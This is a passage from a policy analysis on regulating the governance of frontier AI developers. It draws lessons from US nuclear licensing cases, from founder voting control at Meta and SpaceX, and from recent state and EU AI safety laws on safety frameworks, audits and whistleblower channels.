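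In February 1985 the Commission made that promise a condition, so GPU Nuclear had to keep the enlarged board and the committee unless the Commission agreed otherwise. This is a useful precedent for AI because the company had proposed the check itself and could no longer abolish it alone. The Commission also barred anyone who had operated Unit 2 before the accident from holding a responsible job at Unit 1 without its approval, except for one manager whom investigators had cleared.

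NRC staff had at one point suggested going further and holding the reactor to 25% of full power until the committee was working properly, among other conditions. The Commission decided that the company had already shown enough integrity and did not impose this limit. An AI regulator could still use a similar approach, letting a developer release a model to a limited number of users and allowing more only after seeing the developer's safety committee at work.

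On 29 May 1985 the Commission allowed the restart. Pennsylvania's governor and both of the state's senators had urged the Commission to wait for more hearings on the company's competence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985). The courts refused to intervene, and Unit 1 started up in October, more than six years after the shutdown order.

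### Had the company really changed?

Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. He thought his colleagues had treated each scandal as a separate problem and solved it by moving the people responsible to other jobs, some of them within the company. He saw one pattern, in which managers denied a problem and acted only when it threatened to delay the restart again. He also explained that a company's character matters to the NRC because it can inspect only a small part of what happens at a plant and depends on the company to tell it the truth. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, at least until it had inspectors who understood the models as well as the companies did.

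The majority replied that it had to judge the company as it was in 1985. The old management had gone, and nobody had produced persuasive evidence that the people now in charge had done anything wrong. The majority also noted that GPU Nuclear had sought outside opinions, including one from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built the US Navy's nuclear fleet. *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (Rickover, 1983), requested by GPU Nuclear's parent, concluded that the company had the competence and integrity to run Unit 1. The commissioners gave the company credit for seeking such reviews, but did not rely on their conclusions, which nobody had tested in the hearing. An AI regulator should treat audits that developers pay for with the same caution.

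Asselstine's complaint about the company's motives is good evidence for a mandate. If he was right, managers who did not care enough about training improved it anyway because they could not run the reactor until they did. The company estimated that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million and reduced its shareholders' earnings by about $5 million. A licensing regulator can change a company's behaviour without first changing its managers' attitudes, though the behaviour may worsen once the pressure ends.

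Unit 1 then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. That is consistent with the majority's judgement but doesn't prove it, since even a badly run plant will probably go decades without a serious reactor accident. The accident also frightened every nuclear operator in the country, so its effect can't be separated from that of the fitness test.

### Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy held a licence to run the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and had had no recent disaster to draw attention to it. In 2001 the NRC learned that tubes through the lids of reactors like this one could crack, and it wanted the plants most at risk to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time because an inspection meant shutting the reactor down. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking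 boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

*NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, by Public Citizen, which campaigns against nuclear power, argues that FirstEnergy resisted the deadline for financial reasons. The company's own investigation largely supports this charge, as it blamed managers who had focused on production and done only the minimum that the regulations required.

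GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the regulator, the NRC, should have identified the corrosion but did not. NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but, according to GAO, did not recognise how important these were and did not fully pass on what they knew. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the report did not give a balanced account of its actions.

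The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American plant, much like the examiners inside large banks. Davis-Besse shows that inspectors on site can see the evidence and still miss what it means, which is a warning for proposals to embed evaluators at AI developers. The case also shows a gap in the fitness test, because Section 50.80 gives the NRC a reason to examine a company when control of it changes hands, but FirstEnergy's priorities could deteriorate without such a change. In 2006 the NRC began to consider safety culture in its routine oversight of plants.

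The Davis-Besse plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined its operator, FirstEnergy, $5.45 million but let it keep its licence. Revoking the licence of the only company ready to run a plant is so drastic that a regulator will usually prefer to reform the company, and a regulator of frontier AI developers would probably be just as reluctant to revoke a licence.

### The industry's own inspectors

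American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a power reactor belongs to it. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry, and gives it a grade. INPO keeps the report confidential but shares the grades with all the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those with the worst plants have to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good grades.

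The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to why the companies cooperated. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States, so even the best-run company had a direct interest in improving the worst.

Rees also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and early in 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired. INPO had known about the problem for longer than the NRC and understood it better, but its criticism became decisive only after the NRC acted. Rees concluded that INPO's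 authority rested heavily on the NRC's power to close a plant.

The record of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) bears on the claim that no private means can hold governance checks in place. INPO is one of the strongest examples of industry self-regulation, but it still needed the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC also needed INPO, whose visiting experts ran reactors themselves and could judge management in ways that are hard to write into a regulation. Even the two together can fail, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant. The White House accord on AI safety has no regulator behind it, so it resembles INPO without the NRC.

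AI developers have a weaker reason to help one another than American nuclear utilities had in the 1980s. Those utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could teach another company to run its reactor better without losing customers to it. If one AI developer has a serious accident, the others may face new restrictions, but they may also gain its customers.

### The reforms ordered in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to speed up reactor licensing. It directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, as Power Magazine reports. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman that counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. The letter questions whether the agency has assessed the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent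 oversight.

The rules on who may hold a licence have changed little so far. The NRC (2026) published its largest package of proposals in July. Its summary covers construction, emergency planning, siting, fuel and licence renewal, but mentions no change to the qualifications of licence holders, licence transfers or employee protection. The new exceptions to the foreign control bar come from the 2024 Act, not the order. One proposal in the package does concern governance and would let companies choose a different, internationally aligned framework for quality assurance. The framework's value as a check will depend on whether it protects the independence of quality staff as firmly as the present appendix does.

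The reforms have done more to change how the NRC examines applications. Under a rule finished in October 2026, most contested licensing hearings should end in about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). The standards that applicants must meet stay the same. In November the agency announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, would concentrate on new designs and the issues that matter most for safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The NRC has also overhauled its programme for staff who disagree with a decision (Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026)).

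Much of this is unfinished. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the agency completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order only in October 2026, and a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts at least one final rule in March 2027. Shorter hearings may be adequate for a familiar design from a good company, but they could miss problems in a case like Three Mile Island, where the cheating, the falsified tests and the reprisals against Parks all came to light after the first year. That was an enforcement case, so the new timetable for licence applications would not necessarily apply to it, but an applicant can have hidden problems too.

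### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

The closest similarity between frontier AI and nuclear power is that both have few operators. Fewer companies train frontier models than run American reactors, so a regulator could get to know each company's managers, as the NRC got to know GPU Nuclear's. Some proposals would make permission to build frontier models depend on a similar examination of managers.

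Unlike a nuclear reactor, frontier AI is only partly tied to a physical site. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and which a regulator could order a company to switch off. But the finished model is a file, and once a thief has copied it or the developer has published it, closing the developer's data centres no longer contains the danger.

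A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, so even a long inquiry covers a small part of its life. AI has no such slow construction phase, and ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. This difference in pace is a strong argument against copying nuclear hearings, but a weaker one against testing whether a company is fit to hold a licence. A regulator that examined every model as thoroughly as a reactor would always be behind, whereas a developer's owners, directors and safety organisation usually last through several generations of models. Even these can change within days, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, so an AI regulator would need something like section 50.80 and condition 36 to keep its first judgement up to date.

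GPU Nuclear could wait six years and then sell the same electricity to the same customers, but AI moves so quickly that a frontier developer that stopped for even one year might never catch up. Suspension would therefore be a much stronger threat to an AI company than it was to a utility, but a regulator would hesitate to impose it knowing that it might destroy the company. Smaller sanctions, such as the 25% power limit that NRC staff suggested for Unit 1, would be easier to use.

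## Whether a mandate can bind a controlling founder

A nuclear regulator that distrusts a buyer can block it from taking over a reactor. Governance rules for AI developers would mostly work through the board instead, for example by requiring a safety committee. But the board chooses the committee, and a controlling founder can replace the board, so a law could require a check on the founder and still let the founder pick the people who carry it out.

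### Who can dismiss the director

Suppose the founder of Tarnside, the invented developer, holds 15 million of its 100 million shares. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. The founder then has 150 million votes to everyone else's 85 million, or about 64% of the total. The founder could sell more than a third of this stake and keep control, because about 9.1% of the stock, at ten votes a share, is enough to outvote everyone else.

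Suppose the law says that Tarnside can't release a model without the consent of a committee of independent directors, and the committee's chair persuades it to refuse. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, neither the chief executive nor the other directors can remove her from the board, although the directors can usually take her off the committee. But shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason. Unless the charter forbids it, they can do so by signing a document, without a meeting. The founder could therefore remove her in an afternoon, even if every other shareholder supported her.

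Tarnside would have to replace her with another independent director, and the new chair would know why she left. The founder could also look for someone who favours the release, because tests of independence depend on whether a director works for the company or takes money from it, not on who chose the director.

Delaware law protects directors better if they serve staggered terms, because shareholders can then normally remove them only for serious misconduct. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the company will adopt staggered terms only when its ten-vote shares no longer carry a majority. Its directors would therefore gain this protection only when Mark Zuckerberg lost the power to dismiss them.

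The table compares Tarnside with Meta and with SpaceX, which owns xAI. The voting figures come from Meta's proxy statement and SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), filed shortly before the company listed its shares in June. The founders' ownership stakes are calculated from the share counts in the same documents.

| Company | Founder's share of the stock | Founder's share of the votes | Can the founder win a two-thirds vote alone? |
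|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnside | 15% | 64% | No |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | About 13% | 60.8% | No |
| SpaceX (Elon Musk) | About 46% | About 82% | Yes |

SpaceX's charter gives Musk control over most board seats and over his own removal. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five of the eight. Only holders of a majority of those shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds more than 90% of them. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from the overseers of several investment funds, who pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" nobody can dismiss him unless he votes against himself.

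### Stock-exchange rules

Nasdaq, where both companies list their shares, normally requires a majority of independent directors. It also requires independent directors to set executives' pay and choose candidates for the board. But it exempts controlled companies, in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. A founder with that many votes can therefore run the company without these checks.

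SpaceX uses part of Nasdaq's exemption by having Antonio Gracias, an investor whom the board does not list as independent, on its pay and nominations committee. Meta could use the exemption too but has chosen to have a majority of independent directors. If Nasdaq abolished the exemption, SpaceX would have to replace Gracias on the committee, but little else would change. Five of its eight directors already count as independent, and two of those five, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek, hold seats that Musk controls through his ten-vote shares.

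The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make exchanges require listed companies to have an independent audit committee, and the SEC did so in Rule 10A-3 (2003). Members can't accept any fee from the company beyond their pay as directors, and can't be affiliated with it, which rules out a controlling founder. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, receives confidential complaints from staff about accounting, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. A newly listed company has a year to complete the committee, and SpaceX planned to begin with two members and add a third.

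A safety version of Rule 10A-3 would give Meta and SpaceX a committee that could hire outside evaluators and hear from safety staff without going through Zuckerberg or Musk, so directors would be better informed. But the rule does not protect the members' seats, so either founder could replace them with other independent people. An audit committee also has leverage because a listed company can't file proper annual accounts without an auditor's report. A safety committee would have similar leverage only if the law also required an outside evaluator's report before a release.

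### Independent directors of investment funds

American law goes further for mutual funds. A management company usually sets up the fund, picks its first directors and then charges it fees, so the directors have to supervise the company that chose them. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires at least 40% of the directors to be independent of the manager, and the independent directors must approve the manager's contract every year after an initial period.

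In 2001 the SEC began requiring funds that used certain common exemptions from the Act to have a majority of independent directors, with the existing independent directors choosing any new ones. In 2004, after some managers had let favoured clients trade at other investors' expense, the SEC raised the required proportion to 75% and also required an independent chair.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the SEC had the authority to impose these conditions. But it ruled against the agency for failing to estimate the costs properly and for ignoring the alternative of making funds disclose whether their chair was independent. The SEC readopted the conditions eight days later. In 2006 the court threw them out because the agency had relied on cost data that the public had no chance to comment on. The 40%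 minimum remained in force because Congress had written it into the Act. Legislators who want independent directors at AI developers would be wise to put the minimum in the statute too.

If independent directors could nominate their own successors, Zuckerberg and Musk would lose control of nominations at Meta and SpaceX, but they would still control elections because each can vote directors out alone. Fund directors are better protected, since a fund manager seldom owns enough of the fund to vote them out. Even so, they very rarely dismiss the management company.

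### The Facebook privacy order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already put some limits on a controlling founder. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new controls after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which lasts at least 20 years, sets out the new terms. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said the terms would end founder Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions about users' privacy.

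The order requires a privacy committee of independent directors. Only an independent nominating committee can recommend adding or removing a member. An outside assessor meets the privacy committee every quarter without managers in the room, and the company can't replace the assessor without the committee's approval.

Facebook also had to amend its charter so that, while the order lasts, removing a committee member on a pretext or for doing the committee's work in good faith takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Zuckerberg has 60.8%. Even if BlackRock and Fidelity's parent, the two largest outside holders in Meta's proxy statement, voted with him, he would have 66.0%, still short of two-thirds.

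The same clause would be useless at SpaceX because Musk has about 82% of the votes. To bind him, a clause would have to require a majority vote of the shares he does not control.

The clause has gaps at Meta too. It restricts removing directors mid-term, but Meta's directors stand for election every year, and the clause does not limit how Zuckerberg votes in those elections. The committee also oversees a privacy programme and has no general power to block a product. In 2023 the FTC cited weaknesses the assessor had found and alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, which Meta disputed.

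Facebook accepted all this to settle a case. Amending a Delaware charter takes a shareholder vote, so in practice the clause needed Zuckerberg's support. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement did not meaningfully change the company's structure or financial incentives. The order is a good model for the wording of a mandate, but it doesn't show that a regulator could impose one on a founder who refused.

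### Protecting the head of safety

A law could protect officers as well as directors. Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* quotes an FTC statement that only Meta's privacy committee can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. This protects the officers only to the extent that the committee is independent of Zuckerberg.

Legal protection for an AI developer's head of safety would be stronger if a regulator also had to consent to the dismissal. India has a similar rule for banks: dismissing a chief executive or full-time director has no effect without the central bank's prior approval. For AI developers, such a rule would work as well at SpaceX as at Meta, because the regulator's consent does not depend on who controls the company's votes. Musk would have to explain a dismissal to an official who could also hear the head of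 safety's side.

A founder who can't dismiss the head of safety without a regulator's consent can still cut the safety team's budget, stop inviting its head to meetings and release the model anyway. The law would have to treat demoting the head of safety, or taking away most of their team, as a dismissal. It would also have to let the company remove an incompetent head of safety quickly, since a regulator that fears criticism may prefer to refuse consent.

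### Directors whom the founder did not choose

Some laws give board seats to people whom shareholders can't elect or dismiss. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties. In 2025 the US government made its approval of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel conditional on a special share, which lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions.

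An outside appointee at SpaceX could read the board's papers and question Musk without fear of dismissal. But one director can't outvote the other eight, so the law would also have to give outside appointees control of a committee whose consent the company needs.

Directors appointed from outside are not necessarily vigilant either. The US president could appoint five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the government-chartered mortgage company, and some of these appointees were on the board while the company misstated its accounts by billions of dollars before 2004. Letting the government appoint directors would also give politicians influence over the answers millions of people get from a company's AI models, which is a reason to have an independent body choose the directors instead.

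### Making the extra votes expire

A law could instead end the founder's voting advantage after a fixed period. Some companies already do this in their charters, but SpaceX has set no expiry date. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network PRI, includes a shareholder proposal that Meta phase out its extra votes, perhaps within seven years. Meta's board opposed another proposal on its share structure in 2026, and Barchart (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals that year. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal alone, so the results are weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted.

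Expiry would transform Meta. Zuckerberg would have about 13% of the votes and would need many other shareholders to help him remove a director.

Musk would lose much less at SpaceX. He would still have about 46% of the votes, and some other shareholders would not vote. Attendance figures from Meta's annual meeting (Meta, 2026) imply that about 80% of its one-vote shares took part. If 80% of the SpaceX shares that Musk does not control took part, he would cast about 52% of the total, enough to decide an ordinary board election. The law would also have to cancel his shares' separate right to elect five directors.

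Congress has intervened in shareholder voting rights before. The Investment Company Act requires mutual funds to give their shares equal votes. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the SEC to reorganise electricity and gas groups whose structures distributed voting power unfairly, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1946.

### Approving the founder

The most forceful option is to vet the founder directly. In the United Kingdom, anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) first, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%. The PRA considers the buyer's reputation and finances and the people who would run the bank. Acquiring such a stake without approval is a crime, and the PRA can suspend the shares' voting rights and ask a court to order the sale of the shares. European Union law uses similar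 thresholds, and the United States also vets people who want to control a bank.

Zuckerberg has already encountered such rules. Meta discloses in its proxy statement that it will cover any personal liability he incurs solely as its "ultimate controlling shareholder" when its payments subsidiaries seek regulatory approval abroad. Financial regulators can therefore expose a founder to personal liability through a subsidiary, but the company can remove much of that risk by promising to pay. An AI law could forbid such promises.

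A law that only required approval for new stakes would not affect Zuckerberg, who has controlled Meta from the start. To cover him, the law would have to require existing controllers to apply too, or let the regulator object to them later, as British law does. The regulator could then approve a founder on conditions, such as a promise not to use the extra votes to remove members of the safety committee. If the founder broke the promise, the regulator could suspend those votes.

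A fitness test can't show whether a particular model is safe, and a founder who is honest, solvent and competent may still be reckless about AI. A regulator would also find it very hard to declare Musk or Zuckerberg unfit to control the company he built. It could therefore more credibly threaten to attach conditions to its approval than to refuse it.

### State company law

The state where an American company is incorporated, which may not be where it operates, sets most of the rules for its internal structure. Congress can override state law, as it did for audit committees and mutual funds, but an agency needs clear permission from Congress to do the same. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, because Congress had not given the SEC power over how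 companies divide votes among shareholders.

States also face limits when they regulate companies incorporated elsewhere. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a California rule on shareholder votes to a Delaware company. California would probably have a stronger legal case if it made a governance check a condition of offering AI models in the state than if it tried to change the voting rules of a Delaware or Texas company.

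States also compete for incorporations, which bring in fees and legal work. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla, though the state's Supreme Court largely reversed that decision in December 2025. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas within weeks of the first ruling, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move in June 2024. Other companies left for Nevada, where directors are harder to sue.

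Delaware responded in March 2025 by making it easier for controlling shareholders to defend deals with their own companies. Fair approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders now protects the controller in most such deals, but a deal to buy out the other shareholders needs both approvals for the same protection. Texas strengthened its protections for directors that May.

SpaceX makes full use of Texas law to limit shareholder lawsuits. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of its shares. Among the people in the filing's ownership table, only Musk and Gracias, through his funds, hold that much. Most disputes must go to a new Texas business court or to private arbitration. The law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit" (*Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*).

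A founder's ability to reincorporate in another state matters less for a safety mandate than for investors. Shareholders generally sue over harm to the company or to themselves, not harm to the public, and a regulator could enforce a federal duty against a Texas company as easily as against a Delaware one. Reincorporating would help a founder escape the mandate only if it relied on state law, for example by making safety one of the directors' duties and leaving shareholders to enforce it.

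### When founder control makes a company safer

A founder's extra votes can also help a company be cautious, because a founder with most of the votes can ignore investors who want a model on sale sooner than its makers think wise. Meta's board defends its share structure by saying that it lets the company focus on the long term. Fortune noted in February 2026 that technology companies often justify extra votes this way, while critics reply that such votes make founders less accountable.

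OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives this argument some support, since its board had no bloc of votes it could use to resist employees and investors. If Anthropic's co-founders had no special share, shareholders who disliked the training delay of November 2026 could try to fill three of the seven board seats with people who opposed it. A law that abolished founders' extra votes at every developer might therefore leave some of them more exposed to commercial pressure.

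But the same votes protect a founder who wants to release a model too early. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints, which shows how long a founder can resist outside pressure, but not that he would do so for the sake of safety. Even a cautious founder might change his mind, or die and leave control to someone less careful. SpaceX's charter lets the ten-vote shares keep their extra votes when they pass to family members or certain trusts.

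A narrower law could keep most of the benefit by limiting the founder's votes only on who sits on the safety committee, and by letting the committee delay a release but never order one. A founder who was more cautious than the committee could still hold a model back against investors' wishes, while one who wanted to release it quickly would have to persuade committee members he could not dismiss. Meta would need a version of the FTC's clause that covers the election of committee members as well as their removal, and SpaceX would need committee seats that Musk's shares cannot fill.

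## What the law already requires of frontier developers' governance

Existing AI laws mostly require a developer to describe its governance checks and then act as described, which makes voluntary checks visible and, for as long as the description stands, binding. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's and part of Illinois's start to apply in January 2027, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. A few clauses create a check that a company might otherwise lack, but nearly all of these let someone see or question a decision, not stop it. The main exceptions are a Chinese rule on ethics committees and a set of conditions that apply only to OpenAI. No AI law yet limits how a founder may vote on the members of a safety committee.

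### California's one line on governance

SB 53 requires large developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach ten items. Only the ninth deals with governance. In the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it reads "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". "These processes" are the other items, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators and protecting model weights. All concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

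Under the fourth item, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer therefore has to address the release decision, but need not say who makes it or who can object.

The ninth item arguably assumes that some governance practices exist, since a company can hardly describe how it institutes practices it doesn't have. The California State Assembly's analysis interpreted the bill more loosely, finding that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Under either reading, the company decides what to write. Tarnside, the invented developer, would probably comply by writing that its chief executive reviews the framework once a year.

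Tarnside has to follow the description once it is published. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. But the company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to justify a reorganisation beforehand. Tarnside could abolish its safety committee on 1 March, release a model on 10 March that the committee would have opposed, and publish its reasons on 30 March. The attorney general might argue that the old version binds the company until the new one is published, but the law is unclear on this point.

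SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and its compliance with the framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule also covers statements about risk management practices that the framework doesn't mention. If Tarnside's chief executive told an interviewer that a safety committee approved every release, when the committee had not met for months, the attorney general could act even if the framework never mentioned a committee.

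### The channel to the directors

Regardless of what it writes, a large developer must give its safety employees a way to report anonymously, inside the company, if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. The company must update the person who made the report on its investigation every month, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share that report with the accused person.

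Suppose Tarnside's founder, who sits on the board, orders a release over the objections of the safety staff, and one of them reports it. The chief executive can't lawfully keep the report from the other directors. The clause lets the company withhold it from the founder but doesn't require that. The directors will then know about the objection, but they don't have to act on it, and the founder can replace them if they try. If the report is made the day after a quarterly round, the directors might not see it for nearly three months, and customers may have been using the model for weeks by then.

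Only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents have a right to use the channel, so an engineer on another team has no such right, even after seeing someone bypass a check. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluator METR, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53 to the authorities or to a colleague with the power to correct it.

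Under California law, a safety employee who claims a developer punished them for a protected report has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Britain abandoned a reversed burden of proof for bank managers before it took effect. California's is milder because it falls on the company instead of an individual and applies only to retaliation.

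The attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not for failures involving the channel itself. If the company has no proper channel, or ignores the one it has, an employee may have to sue. A court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

### New York asks for detail and for the owners' names

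New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework must cover the same topics as California's, including internal governance practices. But the text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

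Lawyers disagree about whether this matters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks as identical, while Kodama and Chen think New York's must be more detailed. Kodama and Chen's reading fits the wording better. A sentence saying that senior leaders review risk before release might satisfy California's law, but it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how a company handles the decision.

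RAISE has no equivalent of California's reporting channel and no whistleblower protection of its own. It does add a duty to disclose ownership. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file an ownership statement with the state and renew it every two years or after a material change. The statement has to name everyone with an interest of at least 5% if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded.

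That higher threshold could miss people who control a developer. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each have a majority of the votes at their companies but own less than half of the stock, so they would have to appear only if "interest" includes voting power as well as stock. Leaving them out would be a small loss, because investors can find the same information in the companies' securities filings, but a rule meant to show who controls a developer should at least count voting power.

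New York could strengthen RAISE without a new statute. The Act creates an office, funded by developers, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has experience judging how companies are run. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, ask developers to publish who can halt a release, but the Act gives it no clear power to require that developers give anyone that authority.

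### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework covering the same ten topics and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

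The audit is the most interesting governance provision in any of the three state laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. The auditor would have to find out whether the head of safety has the staff, information and authority to do the job, which an organisation chart can't show. It could perhaps look at what happened the last time the head of safety objected to something.

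The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes away. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

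The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. That is true only of the processes a company's framework promises. If Tarnside's framework promises that its safety committee will review every release, the auditor can check the minutes and report any release the committee did not review. But if the framework gives the head of safety no role in releases, the auditor may write that the head of safety has no power. Tarnside will have to publish that finding, but it will not have broken the law, so bad publicity is the only sanction for weak governance that it has honestly described.

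The Illinois law also lets the developer choose its auditor and hire a different one the next year. Under the Federal Trade Commission's privacy order, Meta can't replace its assessor without the independent privacy committee's approval, and Illinois could adopt the same rule. The Illinois law also doesn't require anyone to give the board the full report, so directors might see only what the public sees unless they ask for more.

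Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act otherwise follows California and New York's template. The Act requires an ownership statement from January 2027, renewed every year. In the Senate-passed text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the internal reporting channel and quarterly reports to directors closely follow California's, and the penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Failing to have the audit is itself a violation.

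### Europe assigns responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers such models can create. It says very little about governance, though a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles) mentions accountability and governance processes as an example of what a company might do. More detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

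Commitment 8 of the code's Safety and Security chapter comes closest to the rules for banks. As the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets it out, a company that signs must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the teams doing the work. There are four responsibilities to assign:

1. Oversight of the company's whole process for managing systemic risk.
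2. Ownership, which means actually managing the risks and responding to serious incidents.
3. Support and monitoring of the people who own the risks.
4. Assurance to the board, or another independent body, that the process is adequate.

A company can divide these responsibilities in whatever way suits its structure. But the code also describes one arrangement that is presumed adequate, and many companies will probably copy it because it is the safest choice. If Tarnside copied it, a committee of its board would handle oversight. The executives who run research and product development would own the risks that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, would monitor those risks and could not also run research or products. A head of internal audit would report to the board on whether the arrangement worked. American regulators asked for much the same separation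 of business units, risk managers and auditors at large banks in 2014.

The bar on combining the monitoring job with research or products could affect appointments. In 2024 Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A company that combined two such jobs today would have to show either that the science post did not include running risky research or that another arrangement met the commitment just as well.

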